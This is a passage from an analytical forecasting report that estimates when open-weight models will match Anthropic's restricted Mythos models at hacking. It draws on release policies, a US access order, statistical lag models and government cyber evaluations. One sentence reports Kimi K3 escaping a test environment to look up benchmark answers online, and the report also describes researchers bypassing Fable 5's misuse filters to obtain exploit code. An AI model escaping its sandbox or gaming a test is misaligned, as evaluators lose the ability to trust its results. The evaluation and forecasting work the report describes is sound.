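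Measuring the lag in hacking from public models would therefore mean comparing open-weight models with roughly Opus 4.8. An open-weight model could match that and still be months behind Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version, with Fable 5.1 going on general release in September while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

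The filters also screen for distillation. If a request seems to be part of an attempt to train a competing model, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. General release therefore gave open developers less to copy than an unfiltered release would have, though the filters stop only the attempts they detect.

### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States and, according to DW, Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

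The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so the fullest account of its reasons comes from Anthropic. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could also write the exploit code.

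If that is right, the order restricted a model for something other available models could already do. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Public access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, and the department could reimpose the restrictions.

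The order matters to forecasters mainly as a precedent. After a letter from one department, every customer lost access to a leading closed model within a day. No government can do the same to model weights that people have already downloaded. Since the order, customers outside the United States have had more reason to prefer open weights, and developers have had more reason to supply them.

### Amodei's announcement of 30 November

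Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the long first training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Amodei, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wanted it slow enough to steer safely.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the news, so investors did not seem to expect much commercial harm.

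*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports three other measures that could affect a forecast. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, had limited internal use of one frontier model pending more tests, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capabilities research. Models already on sale stayed available, and smaller-scale research continued. Amodei expected that research to make up some of the delay, "but far from all".

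The AI Futures Project estimates that it will make up nearly all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The waiting period has a larger effect if it applies to every new model from now on. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

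| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as at Anthropic | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90), as Amodei proposes by law | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Their results agree with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model. A reader of StanislavKrym's post raised the simpler doubt that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, and post-training alone has produced large gains before.

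None of this changes the target for matching Mythos Preview. But the pause in general release could distort later measurements of the gap. If the public frontier stays at Fable 5.2 for some months and an open-weight model reaches its score, the points gap will fall to zero, even though Anthropic may have a much better model that it hasn't released.

Amodei also wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Adding a release delay of 2 to 4 months to a measured lag of 6 to 8 months gives 8 to 12 months, minus any time the open developer waits before release. This is compatible with Amodei's figure if he was counting unreleased models, which he didn't specify.

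### What open developers hold back

Z.ai was the first leading open developer to delay a release on similar grounds. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after security assessments and work on safeguards. Selected partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. OpenAI had similarly delayed the full version of GPT-2 by about nine months in 2019.

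Two weeks hardly matter in a lag of several months. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, but it can enforce that limit only on its own service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or modified the published model.

Moonshot's method applies to everyone who downloads the file. By leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data, the company lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on its unpublished exploitation test from 90.5% to 81%. The scores allow a rough estimate of what this cost in time, since Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% about fourteen weeks earlier. In odds of success, the quantity behind the ECI, the sequence is:

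> Kimi K3: 0.5; K3.1 Pro as released: 4.3; K3.1 Pro without the cuts: 9.5

On a logarithmic scale, the cuts removed about 27% of the improvement over K3, which is just under four weeks of progress at the pace between the two models. This estimate assumes that progress was steady over that period and that Moonshot's test is fair.

The loss to open models as a group was smaller. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. A developer that filters its data lowers the open frontier only if no rival publishes a better open model. The decision also came after the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and after K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

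Alibaba has published the weights of many models in its Qwen family, but in 2025 it offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. The models Chinese developers release openly therefore understate what they can build, as Anthropic's public releases do for Anthropic.

### Reasons to keep publishing and reasons to stop

Open weights attract users. Mozilla reports that in August an open model led monthly requests for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. DeepSeek took first place from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the figures exaggerate open models' share of the whole market. But a Chinese company little known abroad would risk losing these users if it closed its models.

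The drawback of publishing weights is that any hosting company can sell the same model without paying for its training. DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output text in August, which Mozilla calls the first list-price increase for an open model. But a developer that publishes weights can raise prices only until customers move to a cheaper host. As training gets more expensive, developers have more reason to keep their best models closed.

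Amazon has a different incentive because it rents out computers and can earn money when customers run a free model on them. It published Ergo in December, although it also sells access to Claude. Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier at release by Raschka's count, so Amazon gave competitors little they could not already download. That release is therefore weaker evidence about whether Amazon would publish a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

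There are also political reasons both to release models and to withhold them. Z.ai argues that attackers will have AI anyway, so maintainers of open-source software and small security teams need it too. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests. But attackers can remove a published model's safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the model after an accident.

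In mid-August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be looking at ways to regulate open models. By September, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, policymakers in Washington had debated a ban on publishing them and decided against it.

A later ban would bind American developers, and perhaps American hosts such as Hugging Face. It would not stop Moonshot from posting its weights on a Chinese server, which would still fulfill a forecast that only requires "some developer" to publish them. A decision in Beijing could have a larger effect, since most leading open developers are Chinese.

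### A probability of release

A forecaster can handle all this with two numbers. One is the probability, p, that somebody publishes a matching model once open developers can build one. The other is the extra delay, δ, before they do. If F(t) is the probability that an open developer has the ability by date t, then:

> probability of publication by t = p × F(t − δ)

An estimate of p can start with one developer, Moonshot, which published the weights of at least four flagship models in 2026: K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a short record, gives a 5/6 chance, or 83%, that it publishes the next one. A slightly lower figure, about 80%, is safer because both Z.ai and Moonshot became more cautious as their models got better at hacking. The record may also overstate how often Moonshot publishes its models, since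 outsiders would not know about one it had kept private.

If several developers can match Mythos Preview, only one of them has to publish. With n developers deciding independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2ⁿ. But they are not fully independent, because one government could stop several at once. The table allows for such a shared obstacle:

| Developers able to match | No shared obstacle | 10% chance of one | 25% chance of one |
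|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| 2 | 96% | 86% | 72% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% | 74% |

A third developer adds little to p, but the risk of a shared obstacle matters a good deal. For a forecast due in April 2027, 10% seems a fair guess for that risk, because the US government had recently declined a ban and a new law in either country would need to take effect within four months. With that guess, p is between 85 and 90% if at least two developers are capable. If the trend gave a 70% chance of a match by the deadline, the chance of a published match would be 60 to 63%.

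Published lags for open models are measured to the day the weights appeared, so they already include the usual time between finishing a model and posting it. To avoid counting that time twice, δ includes only new kinds of delay. These are about two weeks for a safety review like Z.ai's and, in a forecast about hacking, up to four more weeks for filtering like Moonshot's. The total is between zero and six weeks, and the lower half of that range is more likely because the first developer to publish a match will probably be one that did not wait or filter.

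These numbers should change with the news. If Moonshot or Z.ai offered its next flagship model only as a service, with no date for releasing the weights, the 80% would be too high for that company. If both did so in the same month, a shared cause would be more likely than two separate decisions, and p should fall much further.

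## Calculating a date and its range

The formula for a published match uses F(t), the probability that an open developer has the ability by date t. Calculating F(t) requires a central date and a spread around it. Three methods give a central date, and for Mythos Preview their results can differ by nine months.

### Adding a constant lag

The simplest method needs only a date and a lag:

> date of match = date of the reference model + lag

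It assumes that open developers will take as long to match this model as they took to match earlier ones. Counting from 7 April 2026, the published lags give these dates:

| Lag | What it describes | Date of match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | General ability, Epoch AI | August 2026 |
| 6 to 7 months | Hacking, Epoch AI | October to November 2026 |
| 8 to 10 months | Private benchmarks, Ihle | December 2026 to February 2027 |
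| 12 months | The limit in the new-baseline claim | April 2027 |

The lag therefore has to come from tests like the one named in the forecast. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a range of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But AISI warned that this result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A forecaster who applies a constant lag to Mythos Preview assumes that open models will repeat its jump after the usual delay.

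### Extending the line of open-model scores

The second method ignores the closed models' history and asks how long open models need to gain the missing points:

> date of match = date of the best open model + (reference score − its score) / yearly gain of open models

In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, five open-weight models in a row set a new record for open models, from the updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025 (142.2) to Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 (151.6). A line fitted to their scores rises by 8.9 points a year. Point Estimate put Mythos Preview at 160.35 on the same scale, and the fitted line reaches that score in mid-May 2027.

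That is much later than most dates in the table above. The constant-lag method assumes that open and closed models improve at the same speed, but closed models were gaining about 13 points a year, so in these data open models were slowly falling behind. The date also depends on which open models the line includes. From DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 to K2.6, open models improved at a rate of 13.4 points a year. If that pace continued from K2.6, they would reach 160.35 in mid-December 2026, five months earlier.

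*The Metric*, a web project that tracked how soon other models would match Mythos Preview, extrapolated scores on individual benchmarks instead. Its targets were Mythos Preview's results on GPQA Diamond (94.5%), SWE-bench Pro (77.8%) and CyberGym (83.1%). Its main projection used only five or six data points. A companion page, *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, gave an 85% probability of full parity before the end of 2026.

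The 85% is hard to interpret. The companion page defines parity by downloadable models, but the projection follows the best unrestricted model, which can be closed, such as Opus 4.6. The projection could therefore reach its target before any open-weight model did. Full parity also requires success on all three benchmarks, and if they were independent, each would need a probability of about 95% to give 85% together.

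A new benchmark has too few results to fit a trend line. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) instead uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of answers, and then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score. It also makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is the amount of work put into the model's tools and prompts. This matters for open-weight models because anyone can keep improving a model's tools after its release.

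### Extending the trend in the lag

The third method assumes that the lag itself is changing. Let L be the lag in months when the reference model appears, and let r be the number of months by which the lag shrinks each month. After t months the lag is L − r·t. Open models match the reference model when the lag equals the time that has passed, so:

> months until a match = L / (1 + r)

If the lag starts at six months and shrinks by a quarter of a month each month, open models take 4.8 months to match a restricted model. If the lag grows at that rate instead, they take eight months. For Mythos Preview, the match would come at the end of August 2026 in the first case and in early December 2026 in the second.

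People more often use the trend to predict when open models will catch up with the frontier itself, which happens after L / r months. This estimate is far less reliable because r is small and uncertain. With a six-month lag, it is 12 months if r is 0.5, 24 if r is 0.25, and 60 if r is 0.1. The time to match a fixed model ranges only from 4 to 5.5 months for the same values of r.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) showed in June how unreliable such a forecast can be. Open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a fitted line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks from the same company and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat throughout the period, at just under five months. Open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or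 two on the coding index, but the lag had grown moderately on most of the other tests. Dborin concluded that one could make either forecast, depending on how one measured quality.

On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's count, which uses the related Progress Index. His figures also show how much a projection depends on its starting point. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and K3.1 Pro 64 days. A line ending at K3.1 Pro reaches zero lag in 2047 if it starts from Llama 3.1, in the summer of 2028 if it starts from R1, and around May 2027 if it starts from K3.

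Researchers disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and fell to 3.4 months by June 2026. Ihle's *How far behind are open models?* reports that it was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

A forecaster must also choose how the lag changes over time. *The Metric* found that the time to match a given score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 440 days to 106 in roughly two years. If it kept falling by the same number of days each month, it would reach zero in about eight months. If it kept falling by the same percentage, it would still be about 50 days after a year and would never reach zero. Both curves fit the two end points equally well, so a forecaster needs another reason to choose between them. Assuming a constant lag and letting the range cover a rise or a fall is safer.

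### Adding months for a model above the trend

A constant lag suits an ordinary closed model. For one that was ahead of its time, the formula needs another term:

> date of match = start + lag + lead over the trend

For general ability, adding a lag of six to eight months to a lead of one or two means open models would match Mythos Preview between November 2026 and February 2027. For building exploits, Epoch AI estimates a lead of seven months, which moves the date from late October 2026 to late May 2027 if the lag is six and a half months. The 90% interval for that lead is 3 to 13 months, which gives a range of January to November 2027 before accounting for any other uncertainty.

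OpenAI's o1-preview is the best precedent, because it also jumped well ahead of earlier models. The time open models took to catch up varied by test. They reached some of its scores after 4.3 months, which is about the average delay, but needed 8.5 months on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues built. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, open models had still not caught up with the o1 advance after 11 months.

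Adding the whole lead to the lag probably makes the date too late. The sum is exact only if the lag is measured between the two trend lines. Published lags are measured from closed models that set records, and these tend to lie above the trend line, so the lag already includes some of the lead. If a typical record holder is two months ahead of the trend, only five of Mythos Preview's seven months should be added. The full sum also looks too late because AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a match with a newer Mythos model by November.

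### From a date to a range

Errors in the scores are the easiest source of uncertainty to convert into time. At 8.9 points a year, each ECI point moves the date by 41 days. The interval for K2.6 covers almost 11 points, or more than a year of progress by open models, although much of that error is shared with the closed models and cancels. Ihle points out that the lag also looks too long because of an error that does not cancel. The first model to cross a threshold often does so by chance, and closed models have more chances to cross early because most benchmarks test more of them than open models.

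The small number of past cases matters more. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 8.5, 4.8 and 6 months to match three past leaps. If the next case is drawn from the same distribution as the first n, the chance that it exceeds all of them is 1/(n + 1). With three cases, that gives a one-in-four chance that matching Mythos Preview takes longer than 8.5 months. Past lags also extend further above their average than below it. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

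A single model's estimated lag can vary by months depending on the benchmark. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks. AISI gave the second figure less weight because it is based on fewer tests.

A fitted line leaves most of this out. The range that statistical software gives for it reflects only how far past scores scatter about the line, and assumes that the line continues. For the five open-weight models above, the 90% range for the slope is 4.9 to 12.9 points a year, which puts the match between November 2026 and August 2028. This range is wide only because there are five points. Adding two or three years of older models would narrow it considerably without making the future any more certain.

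Trends sometimes break. For example, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. A gain that a forecaster expected to take 24 months, based on a line fitted to the previous two years, would have taken less than 13. A long, steady record before April 2024 would have increased confidence in that forecast without making it more accurate.

The close fit is also poor evidence of a steady trend, because the scores are records, which can only go up, and almost any series of rising records would fit a line fairly well. The line through the five open-weight models explains 90% of the variation in their scores. The regression doesn't account for the chance that developers withhold a matching model, which has to be included separately through p.

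### A forecast for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. A forecast for hacking needs a test that one outside group has run on both models with comparable tools. Anthropic's comparison includes CyScenarioBench, but according to a note to the results, each laboratory was scored on different tasks, so the score can't serve as a target.

The table gives a central value and a typical error, in months, for each assumption. The true value should fall within one typical error of the central value about two times in three. Most of the typical errors are judgements based on the spreads described above, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

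| Assumption | Central value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in hacking, between AISI's and Epoch AI's figures | 6 | 2 |
| Lead of Mythos 5.2 over the trend | 1 | 2 |
| New delays for safety reviews or filtering | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors in the scores | 0 | 1 |
| Difference between the chosen test and those behind the lag | 0 | 1.5 |
| Faster or slower progress by open developers | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.5 | 3.7 |

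The lead is small because Mythos 5.2 followed several models that had already raised the trend. The central values add up in the ordinary way. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

> √(2² + 2² + 0.5² + 1² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 3.7 months

If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the total error should be larger. Because the error is large relative to the central value, the range should run from the central value divided by a factor to the central value multiplied by that factor. A symmetric range would put too much weight on a match within weeks and too little on a long wait. An error of 3.7 months on a central value of 7.5 months gives a factor of about 1.9 for an 80% range, or 4 to 14 months. The central date is late June 2027, with a range from March 2027 to January 2028.

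For the probability of release, suppose that two developers can match the model and that each would publish with a probability of 80%. A shared obstacle, such as a new law, gets a 15% chance here, more than the 10% for a forecast due in April 2027, because governments have longer to act. Then p is 0.96 × 0.85, or 82%, which gives:

| Deadline | If somebody is sure to publish | Including the chance that nobody does |
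|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2027 | 33% | 27% |
| 9 August 2027 | 64% | 53% |
| 9 November 2027 | 83% | 68% |
| 9 May 2028 | 96% | 79% |

The forecast, as of early December 2026, is therefore:

There is a 68% probability that, by 9 November 2027, some developer will have published the weights of a model that scores at least as high as Mythos 5.2 on an outside group's hacking test, with comparable tools and the same number of attempts.

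Shortening the lag from six months to four raises the probability only to about 72%. Raising the lead from one month to four lowers it to about 53%, and raising the risk of a shared obstacle from 15% to 40% lowers it to about 48%. Studying how unusual Mythos 5.2 is, and what Beijing and Washington might do, is therefore a better way to improve the forecast than refining the lag.

General ability on the Progress Index would give an earlier date, more likely in spring 2027 than in January. The lags Raschka measured at release for R1, K3 and K3.1 Pro, 64 to 130 days, point to a match between mid-January and mid-March 2027. But those lags measure only how much earlier a closed model had reached the open model's score. Open developers still have to make up the 31 points by which Fable 5.2, the public version of the model, leads K3.1 Pro on the index.

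## Comparing the forecast with what happened in cybersecurity

People made the new-baseline claim mainly about hacking, which was also the first area where outside testers could check it. Between June and December 2026, there were three reports that an open-weight model had matched Mythos, each about a different model and based on a different standard.

### What open models had to match

AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", provides one target for open models to match. It has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reports that no model had completed the attack before Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in AISI's test, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude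 Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the stronger version given to Glasswing partners later succeeded in six of ten attempts. Matching Mythos Preview on this network can therefore mean a success rate of 30% or 60%, depending on the version.

ExploitBench tests how well a model can build attacks. Each of its 41 tasks gives the model a real flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% when CAISI ran the test. A third target is Mythos Preview's score of 83.1% on CyberGym.

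### July: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July, AISI published its first comparison of how well open and closed models can hack. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst. The hardest eight call for an expert with at least ten years of practice. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

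The open models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, about as far as Opus 4.5 had got, which put it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI probably underestimated the models slightly because it did not adapt its tools to them.

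AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these two results. They compare open models with closed models from before Mythos Preview, so they show a shorter lag than in 2025 but don't show that open models had matched Mythos Preview. CAISI's tests from the same month show the remaining gap. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview's odds of success were nearly five times as high. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and Mythos Preview 65.6%.

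Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. By Raschka's count it was only 95 days behind in general ability, so it seemed a good candidate to close the gap. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it well below the leading closed models. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The leading models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and K3 did so in none.

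On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the network in one of ten attempts. Until the end of April, only Mythos Preview had finished it. If finishing once counts as a match, an open developer needed less than four months to match Mythos Preview. But a model with a 60% success rate would have less than a 0.2% chance of finishing at most once in ten attempts, so K3 was clearly weaker than the version of Mythos Preview that the Glasswing partners had.

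K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, a model from February. By that comparison, K3 was five to six months behind at attacking networks but only about three months behind in general. The Decoder suggests that K3 was further behind at hacking because Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and similar subjects. An American official had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, whose filters would have kept most hacking out of the copied answers. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Over the next fourteen weeks, Moonshot also more than doubled K3's score for exploiting real flaws, so this weakness did not last long.

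The joint assessment was preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### August to October: GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August with a CyberGym score of 84.5%, slightly above Mythos Preview's. Axios reports that Z.ai had let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments, and that it also outscored Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai presented the model as a challenge to restricted access like that of Mythos. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks of safety evaluation, so they became available around 28 August.

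Z.ai ran the tests itself but, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, used Claude Code, a harness made by its rival Anthropic, at the highest effort setting and without web access. The model therefore could not look up answers online or benefit from a harness Z.ai had built for it. The weakness is the benchmark, which was so close to saturation that a high score could no longer distinguish between strong models.

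ExploitBench left more room for a difference between the models. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, 2.8 points below CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview. The real gap was probably wider, because Z.ai's set-up seems to have given higher scores than CAISI's. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in Z.ai's test and 21.4% in CAISI's. If the set-up changed GLM-5.3's odds of success by the same factor, CAISI would have measured about 50%, seven points below Mythos Preview.

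Epoch AI's index for hacking gives a similar picture. In its issue of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list these scores:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score on the hacking index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April | 162 |
| Mythos Preview (restricted) | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | By October | 171 |

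GLM-5.3 had passed GPT-5.4 but neither of the April models, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

Barry uses the same index to find that open models trail by six to seven months. That figure is the lag on 23 October, when Mythos Preview was six and a half months old and GPT-5.5 was exactly six. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been out for about eight weeks. Measuring to the release of those weights gives a lag of between four and five months, which agrees with AISI's range. A forecaster who treats six to seven months as the lag at release will expect open models nearly two months too late.

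Epoch AI also tried GLM-5.3 on software that people use. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the model could build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks used flaws whose fixes had been published but had not yet reached users. This is strong evidence that the model's skill extended beyond benchmarks, but the test did not cover finding unpublished flaws, which Mythos Preview had become famous for.

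### December: Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 8 December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to reach that level. The networks have stronger protections than The Last Ones, such as antivirus software that runs on every machine. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

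| Network | Starting conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company's network with basic protections | Finished 3 of 10, average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside the network, with tighter protections | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished 0 of 10, best attempt step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no known way in | Finished 0 of 12 | Finished 0 of 12 |

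Both models worked with the same tools. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it.

Ten attempts are too few to show that two models are equally good. If Mythos 5's true success rate on a network were 40% and K3.1 Pro's were only 20%, K3.1 Pro would still succeed in at least as many of its ten attempts as Mythos 5 about 22% of the time. The models' similar averages on Doing Life make such a difference less likely, since those averages include failed attempts. AISI says it can't rule out modest differences.

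Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 4.9 months (148 days) after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and 6.9 months (211 days) after it announced Mythos Preview. Faisal's figure of about four and a half months counts only to the launch of Moonshot's service in October. AISI did not report a score for Mythos Preview on the new networks, so the 6.9-month figure depends on Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 is comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

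AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the ability available to everyone has risen. In July it declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open models did repeat them on these networks after about the usual delay, so the constant-lag forecast of October or November was about right. Adding several months because Mythos Preview was ahead of its time would have made the forecast too late for this ability, though it might still be right for building exploits. Moonshot had also deliberately weakened the hacking ability of the model that produced this result, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes.

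By then, the best closed models had improved further. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, while K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 never finished it. AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027.

### Why people reported a match three times

In June, The Verge and researchers it cited said that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, according to AInauten's *China’s Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity*. That may well be true, since even small open models had recognised one of the flaws Anthropic showcased when testers gave them the relevant code. But GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos at turning flaws into attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that month that GLM-5.2's skill as an agent rivalled that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but CAISI found it weaker than both at hacking.

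The August report rests on a benchmark score, and the December report on complete attacks that one outside group ran for both models:

| Reported in | Open-weight model | Standard it met | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | GLM-5.2 | Finds flaws as well as Mythos in selected scenarios | 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Beats Mythos Preview's CyberGym score in its developer's own test | Five points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index |
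| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5 | AISI did not test exploit-building |

Mythos was also unusually easy to appear to match because, as Epoch AI notes, many early comparisons used its weaker early version or nearly saturated benchmarks, which leave little room for a better model to score higher. Developers could therefore report accurate scores that made their models look comparable to Mythos.

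The checkable version of the new-baseline claim is that an open-weight model will equal Mythos Preview by 7 April 2027 on a named test of finding and exploiting flaws. Whether it has come true depends on the test. On CyberGym, it came true in August, according to Z.ai's own figures. On ExploitBench, Z.ai's and CAISI's figures put GLM-5.3 just short of Mythos Preview, with more than seven months left before the deadline. On AISI's new networks, it came true on 4 November, provided that Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview.

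### Scoring the early estimates

The two matches with dates provide a test of the early estimates. The CyberGym match came 4.7 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the match on AISI's networks came 6.9 months after it. Lambert counted from when a capability exists inside a laboratory, so the intervals for his estimate start on 24 February and are 6.1 and 8.3 months.

| Estimate | CyberGym, around 28 August | AISI's networks, 4 November |
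|---|---|---|
| Naam, about 4 months | Three weeks too early | Three months too early |
| Strait, 5 to 7 months | About ten days too late | Right, by three days |
| Lambert, 6 to 18 months | Right, by a few days | Right |
| Mollick, 8 to 12 months | Three months too late | One month too late |
| New-baseline claim, within about a year | Right | Right |

The match on AISI's networks is the better one for scoring the forecasts, because an outside group tested both models on tasks they had not saturated. By that standard Strait was the most accurate, but he also had the best information. He gave his estimate in June, two months after the announcement, and he works for AISI, which had been privately measuring the lag of open models since 2025.

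Lambert's estimate was also right, but a range of twelve months is hard to miss. One standard scoring rule takes this into account by charging for the width of a range as well as for missing it:

> score = width of the range + (2 / α) × distance by which the outcome missed it

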